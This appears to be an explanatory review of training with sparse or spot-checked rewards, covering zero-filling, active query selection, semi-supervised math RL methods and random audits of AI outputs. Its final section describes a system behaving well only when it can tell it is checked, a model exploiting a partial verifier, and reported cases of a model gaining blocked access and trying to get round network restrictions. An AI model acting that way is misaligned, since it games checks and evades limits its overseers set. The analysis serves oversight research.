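Zero-filling usually beat a learned reward model in these experiments. On two datasets from a maze that a four-legged robot had to cross, zero-filling scored 82.7 and 33.1, discarding the unlabelled steps scored 17.2 and 0.7, and the reward model scored 0 on both. The true reward was zero everywhere except at the goal, so the filled-in values were almost always correct.

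In four tasks with doors and drawers, zero-filling succeeded 56% of the time on average and the reward model 41%. But when the task was closing a door, the reward model succeeded 99% of the time and zero-filling 12%. The overall result depends on which tasks the researchers include.

Yu and colleagues attribute zero-filling's advantage to the direction of the errors. If zero is the lowest possible reward, zero-filling can underrate an action but never overrate it. A reward model makes errors in both directions, and training favours the actions the model overrates. The plant-watering robot described earlier did better with a reward model, but this doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues' result, because the robot faced penalties, which zero-filling hides, and chose some of its own observations.

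*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) combines the two approaches. It trains a reward model on a few labelled demonstrations and on all the other recordings, whose rewards it sets to zero. This makes the model less likely to predict high rewards for unfamiliar behaviour, but it also trains the model to predict zero reward for good unlabelled behaviour.

### What steps without rewards can add

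An agent can also learn from unlabelled steps without assigning them rewards. GRASP, a method from *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), learns rewards only from labelled trajectories (records of single episodes) but uses all trajectories to learn where actions lead. It then subtracts separate safety margins for uncertainty about the rewards and uncertainty about where actions lead.

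Suppose n trajectories have rewards and N do not. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the return that the learnt policy loses compared with the best one is at most:

√(d_r · H² / n) + √((d_p + d_r)² · H⁴ / (n + N))

H is the number of steps per trajectory, and d_r and d_p are the numbers of features used to describe the rewards and the transitions. The first term measures uncertainty about the rewards, and only the number of labels controls it. The second term measures uncertainty about the transitions and depends on all the data.

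Adding 900 unlabelled trajectories to 100 labelled ones divides the bound's second term by √10, or about 3.2, and leaves the first unchanged. Halving the first term takes four times as many labels, regardless of the amount of unlabelled experience. The observation rate, n/(n + N), does not determine the bound by itself.

The simulations used 48 features for each part and eight steps per trajectory. With these values, the transition term is larger than the reward term until there are about 12,000 trajectories for each labelled one. This figure comes from a worst-case guarantee with its constants left out, but it agrees with Efroni and colleagues' result that learning where actions lead can require more experience than learning the rewards.

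Zhang and colleagues varied the share of labelled trajectories while keeping the total at 1,000 when rewards were 0 or 1, and at 1,500 when they could take any value between 0 and 1. Keeping the unlabelled trajectories gave a higher average return than discarding them at every share tested. The gain was largest when few trajectories had labels, and the return approached that of the fully observed baseline as the share rose. Both versions used the same labels, so the difference came entirely from the transitions in the unlabelled trajectories.

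This is one of the cleanest sweeps available, but it uses predefined features instead of a deep network. The simulated recordings were also quite good, since 70% of their actions came from the best policy and the rest were random.

The researchers applied the method to the medical records of 4,295 people with multiple sclerosis. Among patients with at least one disability score, 37–44% of scores were missing in each six-month period. When scores are missing at individual steps, the guarantee requires that the chance of recording a score depend only on the patient's recorded state and treatment, not on the score itself. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also learns transitions from unlabelled data and uses a cautious lower estimate of the reward. With more unlabelled data, the recordings are more likely to include the situations its guarantee requires.

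### Does choosing the queries help?

The studies above mostly label a random share of the data or whatever happens to have a reward. An agent that chooses its own queries might need fewer labels. In theory, the number can be surprisingly small. Kong and Yang, in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, first let the agent explore without rewards. It then draws up a list of actions to ask about. Each new choice is the action on which reward functions could still disagree most, even if they nearly agree on the actions already listed. Only then does a person say whether each listed action is good or bad. The number of queries is at most of this order:

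H · dim²

Here dim measures the complexity of the possible reward functions. With 10 steps per episode and a dimension of 5, this gives 250 queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number of queries does not grow when the environment becomes more complex or the user wants a policy closer to the best one.

This is possible because every true reward is either 0 or 1, and the person answers correctly more than half of the time by a fixed margin. Once the agent has classified an action correctly, it knows the reward exactly. Kong and Yang note that practical systems already learn from hundreds or thousands of queries over about a million steps. But their bound requires the reward function to come from a known, fairly simple family, as measured by its dimension, and the dimension of a large neural network may not be small.

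Lindner and colleagues tested a method that keeps several candidate policies that could each be best. It finds the two whose difference in return is most uncertain, then chooses the query that would reveal most about that difference. In a corridor where a simulated robot must stop at a goal, the agent was allowed 20 ratings of short clips. The table shows the regret of the resulting policy.

| Way of choosing queries | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
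|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Most information about which policy is better | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with candidate policies chosen only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries to gain the most information about the reward worked worse than choosing them at random. It spread the queries over the whole corridor, including parts that did not matter for the decision. The successful method started with clips near the robot's initial position and moved to others as the policy improved. These agents used a statistical reward model with well-chosen features, whose uncertainty is easier to measure than a neural network's.

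The advantage was less consistent with a neural reward model, SAC and 1,400 comparisons. The method learnt faster on average over eight control tasks and was clearly better on Hopper. It did about as well as the competing methods on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and worse than random queries on HalfCheetah. Some of the variation may come from the available clips, because the method also drew clips from its candidate policies.

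### Where the savings appear and disappear

Christiano and colleagues had found a similarly mixed result. They trained three reward models, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. They called this method a crude approximation and suggested using the value of information instead, citing a proposal by Krueger and colleagues.

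Later work was more favourable to disagreement. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, includes methods that choose queries at random, by disagreement between models, by the uncertainty of a single model, or by rules that spread the queries over different kinds of behaviour. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement in all its experiments because it had reliably produced the best policies on that benchmark.

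In simulations from *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), random selection needed 958 queries to predict preferences with 10% error. Choosing the queries with the most information about the reward reduced this to 563 (41% fewer), and a method that looks ahead to how an answer would change the learnt preferences needed 413 (57% fewer). But in the problem with the most dimensions, the information-based rule needed more queries than random selection. Noisy answers raised the number of queries every method needed and increased the relative advantage of choosing queries over selecting them at random.

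*LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs of clips out of a pool ten times as large as needed. The amount of behaviour each query covered mattered more than which clips it contained. Random selection achieved most of the possible return without an uncertainty estimate.

These rules for choosing queries need an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, which is hard to obtain for a large neural network. Training an ensemble of separate networks takes a lot of computing. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network, takes less, but researchers disagree about how well it works. Zhou and Biyik instead track uncertainty along a small number of directions in which the network's parameters can vary, and update this estimate after each answer. On simulated control tasks, their method learnt at least as much from a given number of comparisons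 as four widely used alternatives, and ran much faster.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a substantial advantage over random queries in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In each query, an expert demonstrates ten steps from a chosen situation. A demonstration shows what to do as well as which outcomes are good, so this advantage may not carry over to queries that reveal only a reward.

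Active selection can save labels but use more computing than those labels are worth. Lindner and colleagues' deep version took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the simpler methods. People in Christiano and colleagues' experiments needed three to five seconds per comparison, so all 1,400 comparisons would take less than two hours. Spending 60 extra hours of computing to avoid some of them makes little sense. If each label were a £5,000 evaluation, as in the medical trial, avoiding a single one would probably pay for the extra computing.

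## How many graded answers does a language model need?

With language models, researchers can hide the rewards for a chosen share of the training questions, keep the rest of the training the same, and compare the result with training in which every reward is observed. Such clean comparisons are mostly missing from research on control and games. Most of the language-model experiments use mathematics questions.

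### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model reads a question and writes its reasoning, then an answer. A program compares this answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, it runs the model's code on a set of tests instead. Training reinforces all the reasoning that led to a correct answer, even if some of the steps were wrong. The program costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to supply the reference answers, and in fields such as medicine and finance this takes an expert.

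Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the policy-gradient method that most of these studies use. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, usually eight, and GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

Advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO uses the group average as the baseline, so it doesn't need a second network to predict the expected return. It also limits how far a single update can change the model. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

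### Why researchers label whole questions

Because GRPO learns from comparisons within a group, it matters how the grades are distributed. Suppose a grader marks each answer with a probability of 20%. The chance that a group of eight contains at least two grades is:

1 − 0.8⁸ − 8 · 0.2 · 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.50

Half of the groups therefore allow no comparison. In the other half, the grades are useful only if they differ. If the model gets half of its answers right, only 31% of groups contain both a correct and a wrong graded answer, and these groups average fewer than three grades each. About half of all grades fall in the remaining groups, where they have no effect. If the grader instead marks all eight answers to a fifth of the questions, 99% of the graded groups contain both correct and wrong answers.

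A learner could compare a single grade with a predicted success rate for the question, but it would then have to estimate that rate separately, which GRPO avoids. Labelling whole questions also suits mathematics, because the program can use one reference answer to grade any number of attempts. In these studies, a label is therefore the correct answer to one question, and each label yields many graded answers.

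### Predicting the missing grades

*MemReward* compares ways of using unlabelled questions. Its training set contains 5,546 questions from ten collections covering mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and 1,108 of them (20%) have labels. Before reinforcement learning starts, the language model answers the labelled questions, and a reward model learns to predict which answers are correct. The reward model is a graph neural network, which combines information from linked items. It links each question to the seven most similar labelled questions, and to the reasoning and final answer in each attempt. During reinforcement learning, answers to labelled questions receive true rewards, and answers to the other questions receive predicted rewards rounded to 0 or 1.

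The table shows average scores for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Treatment of unlabelled questions | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| Reward the model's most confident answers | not tested | 72.6 |
| Ask a language model fine-tuned on the labels | 63.3 | 75.7 |
| Take a majority vote among similar labelled questions | 64.5 | 76.0 |
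| Spread labels between similar questions by a fixed rule | not tested | 76.0 |
| MemReward | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| True rewards for all questions | 70.5 | 79.1 |

On the 3B model, MemReward reaches 97.3% of the fully labelled score, but training without the unlabelled questions already reaches 95.6%. It is more informative to measure how much of the remaining gap to the fully labelled score the predicted rewards close. They close 39% of it on this model and 69% on the smaller one. On Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, they close 48% and 63%.

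They help less when correctness is a matter of judgement. MemReward closed 35% of the gap when another language model judged whether answers were truthful and informative, and 29% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred.

The researchers also varied the share of labelled questions for the 3B model:

| Questions labelled | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
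|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.0 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 79.1 |

The score rises by about 0.3 points for every additional 10% of labels, with no threshold below which training fails. Repeated runs typically differ by about 0.5 points, which is enough to explain the small dip at 40%.

On the three collections that supplied no labels for the reward model, the 1.5B model scored 58.8 when trained only on labelled questions, 62.8 with predicted rewards and 63.6 with true rewards. The 3B model scored 64.4, 67.0 and 67.2. A reward model trained only on general-knowledge questions also improved training on mathematics, raising the average score from 77.4 to 80.8. This worked partly because its input includes the language model's reasoning, and sound reasoning may look similar in different subjects.

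The 20% figure leaves out the 2,217 labelled validation questions that every training setting uses to choose which version of the model to keep. With these included, the 20% setting uses 3,325 labels, or 43% of the 7,763 in the fully labelled setting.

The number of graded answers is much larger than either figure. A run of 410 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight answers per question, produces about 420,000 answers. The 1,108 training labels are enough to grade about 84,000 of them. For a task such as essay writing, where a person has to grade each answer separately, the same training would require about 84,000 grades.

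### Coin tosses as rewards

A further test casts doubt on whether MemReward's gains come from accurate predictions. The researchers reversed some of the predicted rewards for the 1.5B model and left the true ones unchanged.

| Predicted rewards reversed | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 68.1 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 58.1 | 47.1 |

Reversing each predicted reward with a probability of 50% removes all information about the answer. The model still scored 67.1 with these random rewards, compared with 62.7 when the unlabelled questions were discarded, so it kept about 80% of its gain from MemReward.

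The researchers attribute this robustness to the true rewards and to GRPO's comparisons within groups, which reduce the effect of isolated mistakes. That explains why random errors do little harm, but not why giving the unlabelled questions random rewards works better than discarding them. One possible reason is that a learner that discards them repeats its remaining questions so often that it may fit them too closely. In the same number of steps, it goes through its 1,108 questions about 47 times, while a learner that keeps all 5,546 goes through them fewer than ten times. Random rewards would weaken this effect, because on average they favour no answer over another.

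Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones, as with other imputed rewards. On the 3B model, rewarding the most confident answers scored lower than discarding, because the model can be confident and wrong. The researchers tested only random errors and leave systematic ones to future work.

### When the model grades itself

A model can also train without any labels by using its own answers to set the reward. In majority voting, the model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Other methods reward the model for assigning high probability to the words it writes, on the assumption that a more confident answer is more likely to be right.

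Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, but five of the model's eight answers are 12 and three are 15. Majority voting rewards the five wrong answers, so the model learns to answer 12 more often. Once all eight answers are 12, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and training on this question can no longer correct the mistake. If this happens on many questions, the model becomes confidently wrong and its performance collapses.

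In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) saw such a collapse within tens of steps of training Llama-3.1-8B without labels. The collapse doesn't appear in the final scores because the researchers used a validation set to choose the best version of the model from each run. In those scores, majority voting raised the mathematics average from 17.1% to 19.5%.

Simply adding a few labels to prevent the collapse helped little. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, on 1,000 labelled questions and reached 39.4%. Adding 3,000 unlabelled questions with self-generated rewards raised this score by at most 0.6 points, and using majority voting to generate the rewards lowered it slightly. The true rewards correct the model's mistakes on the labelled questions but don't stop it from rewarding wrong answers to the unlabelled ones.

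### Filtering questions by their learning curves

TRAPO therefore tries to identify the unlabelled questions on which the majority answer is probably right. It works as follows:

1. Train on the labelled questions alone for several passes, while also recording the model's answers to the unlabelled ones.
2. After each pass, calculate every question's pass rate. For a labelled question, this is the share of answers that are correct. For an unlabelled one, it is the share that agree with the majority.
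3. Compare each unlabelled question's sequence of pass rates with the average sequence for the labelled questions.
4. Train on the unlabelled questions whose sequences are most similar, using the majority answer as the correct one.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how close two lists of numbers are to having the same proportions. Suppose the average pass rates for labelled questions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 over three passes. An unlabelled question with rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 has a similarity of almost 1. If the rates instead fall from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.3, because the model's answers agree less often as it learns from the labels, the similarity is 0.78. But if the model gradually settles on the same wrong answer, its pass rates rise as they would for a correct one, so the filter cannot separate the two cases.

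The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests and on three tests of general knowledge and science.

| Training method | Labels | Unlabelled questions | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Best label-free method | 0 | 45,000 | 38.3% | 48.4% |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Simple mixture | 1,000 | 3,000 | 40.0% | 49.7% |
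| TRAPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6% | 56.1% |
| Labels only | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1% | 56.7% |
| TRAPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6% | 59.7% |
| Labels only | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5% | 57.3% |

With 1,000 labels, TRAPO came within about half a point of a model trained with labels for all 4,000 questions. The filter therefore recovered most of the benefit of the 3,000 missing labels.

The more striking result, that 4,000 labels beat 45,000, is weakly supported in mathematics. The difference there is 0.1 points, while repeated runs of TRAPO with 1,000 labels varied by about 0.4, and the model trained with 45,000 labels did better on two of the six tests. TRAPO's lead in the other subjects is more substantial, at 2.4 points.

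The two models differed in computing time per question as well as in their labels. Training on 45,000 labelled questions took only 2.3 times as long as training on 4,000, so each of the 45,000 received about a fifth as much. Yang and colleagues point out that many passes over a small, well-chosen set can beat fewer passes over a large one. The model with 45,000 labels might therefore have done better with more training.

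### Labels, questions and the observation rate

Yang and colleagues also varied the total number of questions and the share with labels. The table gives TRAPO's average mathematics score.

| Total questions | 12.5% labelled | 25% labelled | 50% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.7% | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| 2,000 | 40.7% | 41.0% | 41.5% |
| 4,000 | 41.7% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| 16,000 | 44.1% | 45.6% | 45.9% |

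Three of these settings use 500 labels. The score is 39.1% when half of 1,000 questions are labelled, 41.0% when a quarter of 2,000 are, and 41.7% when an eighth of 4,000 are. The score rises as the observation rate falls because the model has more unlabelled questions to practise on. With 16,000 questions, doubling the labels from 4,000 to 8,000 adds only 0.3 points.

In the smallest setting, 125 labelled and 875 unlabelled questions gave 39.7%, about the same as when all 1,000 were labelled.

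### Reading the model's internal signals

*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that TRAPO's filter discards most of the useful unlabelled questions, selecting only 12.3% of those where the majority answer was right. Individual learning curves fluctuate, so the curves of many good questions do not resemble the average. The majority answer was also wrong for about 18% of the questions the filter selected.

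GeoMin instead uses the network's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. It treats the list of activations at the end of each answer as a direction in a high-dimensional space. After some training, correct and wrong answers tend to point in different directions, and GeoMin learns the typical direction of each from labelled questions. It then accepts an unlabelled question if the majority answers point in the "correct" direction and the minority answers point in the "wrong" one. It accepted 88.5% of the questions whose majority answer was correct, and only 10.5% of the questions it accepted had a wrong majority answer.

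Before training, the directions of correct and wrong answers are barely distinguishable, so GeoMin first trains only on labelled questions. During this stage, it triples the weight of questions on which the directions still overlap. Without this stage, the final mathematics score was 3.7 points lower.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, using difficult mathematics questions. The 0% column below shows majority voting without labels, and the 100% column shows ordinary training with every label. The other columns show GeoMin.

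| Questions labelled | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mathematics score | 42.7% | 44.2% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 48.4% | 46.7% |

With 10% of the answers labelled, GeoMin scored 1.2 points higher than the model trained with all the labels, while TRAPO scored 43.8%. In other subjects, GeoMin scored 69.5%, compared with 70.0% for that model.

Hiding labels cannot in itself make a model better, so the lead in mathematics must come from chance or from other differences in training, such as the extra weight on ambiguous questions. When Zhu and colleagues left out the unlabelled questions, GeoMin's score fell by 1.7 points to about 46.2%. A model trained on only the labelled 10% of the questions scored within half a point of one trained with labels for all of them. The unlabelled questions helped, but most of the improvement over the untrained model's 29.5% did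 not depend on them.

### Verifiers and judges

Another way to use a few labels is to train a verifier, a model that reads an answer and predicts whether it is correct. Judging an answer can be easier than producing a correct one. Kato, Chu and colleagues (*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, 2026) trained a verifier on 200 labelled mathematics questions. They then had a small model with 0.5 billion parameters answer 100,000 unlabelled questions and kept the 2,911 answers that the verifier most confidently accepted.

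| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 labels | 26.6% |
| 200 labels and all 100,000 unverified answers | 25.6% |
| 200 labels and the 2,911 selected answers | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labels | 30.6% |

The verifier discarded 97% of the answers, and the remaining 3% helped about as much as 2,800 more labels. Keeping all the answers gave worse results than using the 200 labels alone. As with TRAPO, the benefit came from choosing which unlabelled answers to ignore.

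The test has only 500 questions, however, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points and the gain of 3.5 points could be partly luck. The researchers also used 500 labelled questions for validation, more than twice the headline figure of 200. They trained the model to imitate the selected answers instead of using reinforcement learning, so it never learnt from its mistakes.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, with a stronger language model judging answers to unlabelled questions. The judge reads an answer and replies "yes" or "no", and the reward depends on the probabilities it gives to these two words. For models with fewer than a billion parameters, combining these rewards with true ones raised scores by 5 to 10 points over true rewards alone. For a model with 6.7 billion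 parameters, the gain was about 1.5 points. Because this method replaces labels with a stronger model's mathematical knowledge, it does not show how few labels are enough without such a judge.

### Which questions deserve a label?

In MemReward and TRAPO, the labelled questions are a random sample. For a learner that requests labels selectively, as in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, the GRPO formula gives some guidance on what to request. If the model answers a question correctly with probability s, a group of eight contains both correct and wrong answers with probability:

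1 − s⁸ − (1 − s)⁸

This is 99% when s is 0.5, 57% when it is 0.1 or 0.9, and 8% when it is 0.01 or 0.99. Labels are therefore most useful on questions of medium difficulty. These questions can often be identified before labelling, because the learner's answers to them differ.

When all eight answers to a question agree, they produce no advantage, whether they are right or wrong. Labeling only the questions on which the answers disagree would therefore save many labels, but it would miss the model's most confident mistakes. Labels for those mistakes can still help train a reward model or verifier to recognize convincing wrong answers, and they show researchers what training has failed to fix.

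As in control tasks and games, labels chosen at the start may soon be out of date, and choosing them carefully may not reduce the number needed. Yang and colleagues leave open which labelled questions best guide training on the unlabelled ones.

### Did the models already have the skill?

These models may need few labels because they can already solve many of the problems, and training mainly makes them more reliable. Several results support this explanation.

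Training without any labels produced most of the improvement that training with labels did. In TRAPO's experiments, the best label-free method achieved 73% of the gain from 45,000 labels. In GeoMin's, majority voting achieved 77% of the gain from full labelling. Training on a majority vote gives the model no new information and can only make its most common answer more common.

Some of the gain had little to do with reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 18.2% on a set of school science questions. Most of these have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form. After training by majority vote on unlabelled mathematics questions, it scored 80.5%. The same training raised Qwen3-8B from 29.7% to 92.3%, compared with 93.9% for full labelling. The models cannot have learnt school science from their own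 votes on mathematics, so they must have known most of it already.

Training on a single labelled question raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on a standard mathematics test from 36.0% to 73.6% (Wang et al., 2025, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*). Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same test by about 21 points, compared with 29 for true rewards, but often failed to help models from other families (Shao et al., 2025, *Spurious Rewards*).

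The MemReward experiment with coin-toss rewards fits this pattern, since it also used a Qwen model. Yang and colleagues gained more than 20 points from 1,000 labels with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only about 3 points from 2,000 labels with Llama-3.1-8B. Kato and colleagues note that models may already have seen the questions in popular mathematics tests, so they chose a collection where they thought this was less likely.

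Existing skill does not explain all of the gains. In TRAPO's experiments, true rewards raised the score 7 points above the best label-free result, and MemReward's predicted rewards also improved Llama models. Labels prevented the collapse that label-free training can cause. But the studies mainly measure how many labels it takes to bring out an existing skill, in models with at most 8 billion parameters.

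Teaching a new skill could require many more. If a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct one about 0.8% of the time. In one pass over 1,000 labelled questions, GRPO could learn from about eight groups, because the others would contain only wrong answers and so wouldn't show the model what to do instead.

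## What do these results imply for training on spot-checked rewards?

Unlike mathematics questions, medical advice and research summaries have no answer key, so an expert has to read each output to grade it. Under a spot-check scheme, the expert grades only a randomly chosen share p of an AI system's outputs. Training then uses those grades alone or combines them with a reward model's predictions of the rest.

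### Christiano's case for random checks

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made the original argument for this scheme in a series of blog posts. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, the system consults a person before each decision with a small probability, say 0.001%. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction. A million decisions then need only about ten consultations, and the person can spend hours on each one even if the system acts within seconds. If the system predicts people well, any failure comes from either a wrong prediction or a mistake the person would have made too.

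*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* applies the idea to training. Developers usually collect labelled data before they release a system, and the system may later meet different situations. In Christiano's scheme, the system instead acts first, and a random draw then decides whether someone labels the case. If the system cannot predict the draw, the labelled cases are a fair sample of all cases, so a system that does well on them must also do well on the others. Christiano expected a sophisticated learner, which also learns from unlabelled cases, to need few enough labels to keep the scheme affordable. The experiments with mathematics questions support this expectation for skills that a model already has.

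Random checks are slow to correct mistakes, however. In *Handling adversarial errors* (February 2016), Christiano considers a learner that gets feedback on 1% of its decisions. On average, it makes 99 unchecked bad decisions before one is checked, so a guarantee of at most ten checked mistakes allows about 1,000 bad decisions in total. The same factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of a check, multiplies regret in a bandit with a fixed gap.

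Christiano also gives an example in which a single error does disproportionate harm. A system must say whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. The checker asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the original answer if all three answers are consistent. It then picks one half at random and repeats the process until it reaches a single number, which a person can check by hand. If the system is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its overall answer is wrong, but the checker reaches 1 only about once in 8,000 attempts. He concludes that something has to direct the checks towards the cases most likely to be surprising.

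### When the checks depend on the content

The results for random observation assume that every output is equally likely to be checked. Suppose a system writes equal numbers of short and long reports, with faults in 1% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones. Busy experts check 2% of the short reports but only 0.2% of the long ones. Out of 100,000 reports, they check 1,000 short ones and find 10 faults, and check 100 long ones and find 20. The fault rate among the checked reports is 30/1,100, or 2.7%, while the true rate is 10.5%. The system also receives ten times as many grades for short reports during training, although most of the faults are in long ones.

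If the developers know these two rates, they can correct the estimate with inverse-probability weighting. The 10 faults found in short reports represent 10/0.02 = 500 faults, and the 20 found in long reports represent 20/0.002 = 10,000, for the correct total of 10,500. They cannot do this when experts check the outputs that users complain about, because nobody has measured how the chance of a check then depends on output quality.

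### When the system can tell which outputs count

In a monitored Markov decision process, the agent sees the monitor's state, so it can learn one policy for when the monitor is on and another for when it is off. An AI system can do the same if anything in its input indicates whether a check will follow. Training on the grades alone then shapes only how it behaves when checked, and its behaviour the rest of the time depends on its earlier training and how it generalises.

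If such a system gives good answers 98% of the time under checks and 60% of the time otherwise, and experts check 1% of its outputs, its true average is 60.4%. The checks give an estimate of 98%, and more checks of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because the system may have learnt from graded examples that differ recognisably from its ordinary work.

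If the random choice of whether to check an output is made after the output exists, the input can't reveal that choice. The checks also have to continue after release. Christiano points out that there is no guarantee for a system that developers train for a month and then release without further training. He adds that if a model did well in training because only successful models survived, it may behave differently once that pressure stops.

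A reward model can reduce the difference between the two policies if it receives the output but no information about whether a check took place. It then predicts the same reward for the same output, checked or not, as the plant-watering robot's reward model did. Training on these predictions pushes both policies towards the same behaviour, but only as far as the predictions are correct.

### When the grades are wrong

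Random grading errors mostly slow learning down. If an expert reverses a good-or-bad grade with probability e, a system whose outputs are good with probability q receives this average grade:

Average grade = e + (1 − 2e) · q

With e = 10%, every measured difference in quality shrinks to 80% of its true size. The better behaviour still gets the higher average grade, but telling the two apart takes about 1.6 times as many checks (1/0.8²). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language model training is robust to erroneous rewards.

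Human graders can be careless or hostile. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for several AI companies who either rated responses at random or deliberately chose the worst. The signal shrinks to 90% of its size if 10% of raters choose at random between two responses, and to 80% if they choose the worst. Other contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. Using AI could do more damage than choosing at random, because raters who consult the same model may all make the same mistakes. On OpenAI's projects, second-level reviewers check the raters' work, with instructions to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue.

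Systematic errors are more dangerous, as they are in predicted rewards. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study an automatic verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. They prove that developers cannot detect these errors from the training record, however much of it they collect, because the verifier gives the same rewards whether an accepted answer is right or wrong. Developers need another source of information about correctness.

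Random audits can supply feedback that a fixed, partial check misses. In one experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

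Moya and colleagues then audited a random share of the accepted answers and added a correction to each training update to make the errors they found less likely. They removed any component of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate, so that each small drop in accepted errors brings an equal rise in correct answers. The model answered correctly 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% of the time when they audited a quarter of them.

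A quarter is still a large share to audit, and the task had one planted shortcut, so each audited error taught the model about nearly all the others. The accompanying theorem assumes that the audits cover every kind of error the model makes. An audit rate of 1% on varied work with many kinds of error would be a much harder test.

### How precisely do checks measure average quality?

When the three conditions hold, the precision of the estimated quality depends on the number of checks, n, and hardly at all on the share p. If a proportion q of outputs is good, then:

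Standard error = √(q · (1 − q) / n)

For q = 90%, 200 checks give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so the estimate falls within about 4.2 points of the truth 95% of the time. With 2,000 checks, it falls within 1.3 points. These ranges are nearly the same whether the checks come from 20,000 outputs or 20 million.

Comparing two versions of a system takes more checks, because both estimates contain errors. The estimated difference is accurate to about 1.9 points with 2,000 checks of each version, and to about 5.9 with 200. Many of the improvements in the language model experiments were smaller than that.

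### How many checks does it take to see a rare failure?

Suppose a system fails seriously once in 10,000 outputs and experts check 1% of its work. An output is then both a failure and checked with probability 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. The chance that the experts have seen no failure after N outputs is:

P(no failure seen) = (1 − 0.000001)^N ≈ e^(−N/1,000,000)

This falls to 5% at N ≈ 3 million, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 3 million outputs and 30,000 checks. By then the system has failed about 300 times. A higher rate of checks does not reduce the number of checks needed, but it does reduce the number of failures that happen in the meantime:

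| Share checked | Outputs needed | Checks needed | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 3 million | 30,000 | 300 |
| 10% | 300,000 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 100% | 30,000 | 30,000 | 3 |

By the same calculation, if n random checks find no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rate could still be as high as 1.5% after 200 checks without a failure, or 0.15% after 2,000.

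Grading errors make rare failures even harder to measure. If experts miss a fifth of the failures they read, they need 37,500 checks instead of 30,000. If they also raise a false alarm on one good output in 1,000, 30,000 checks produce about 30 false alarms alongside the three real failures.

One in 10,000 is a realistic rate. *Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's findings from reviewing several hundred thousand training transcripts of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The last row of the table below comes from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* and concerns earlier versions of the model.

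| Behaviour | Share of episodes or transcripts | Random checks for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access that the environment had blocked | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Trying to get round network restrictions | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Succeeding | 0.01% | 30,000 |
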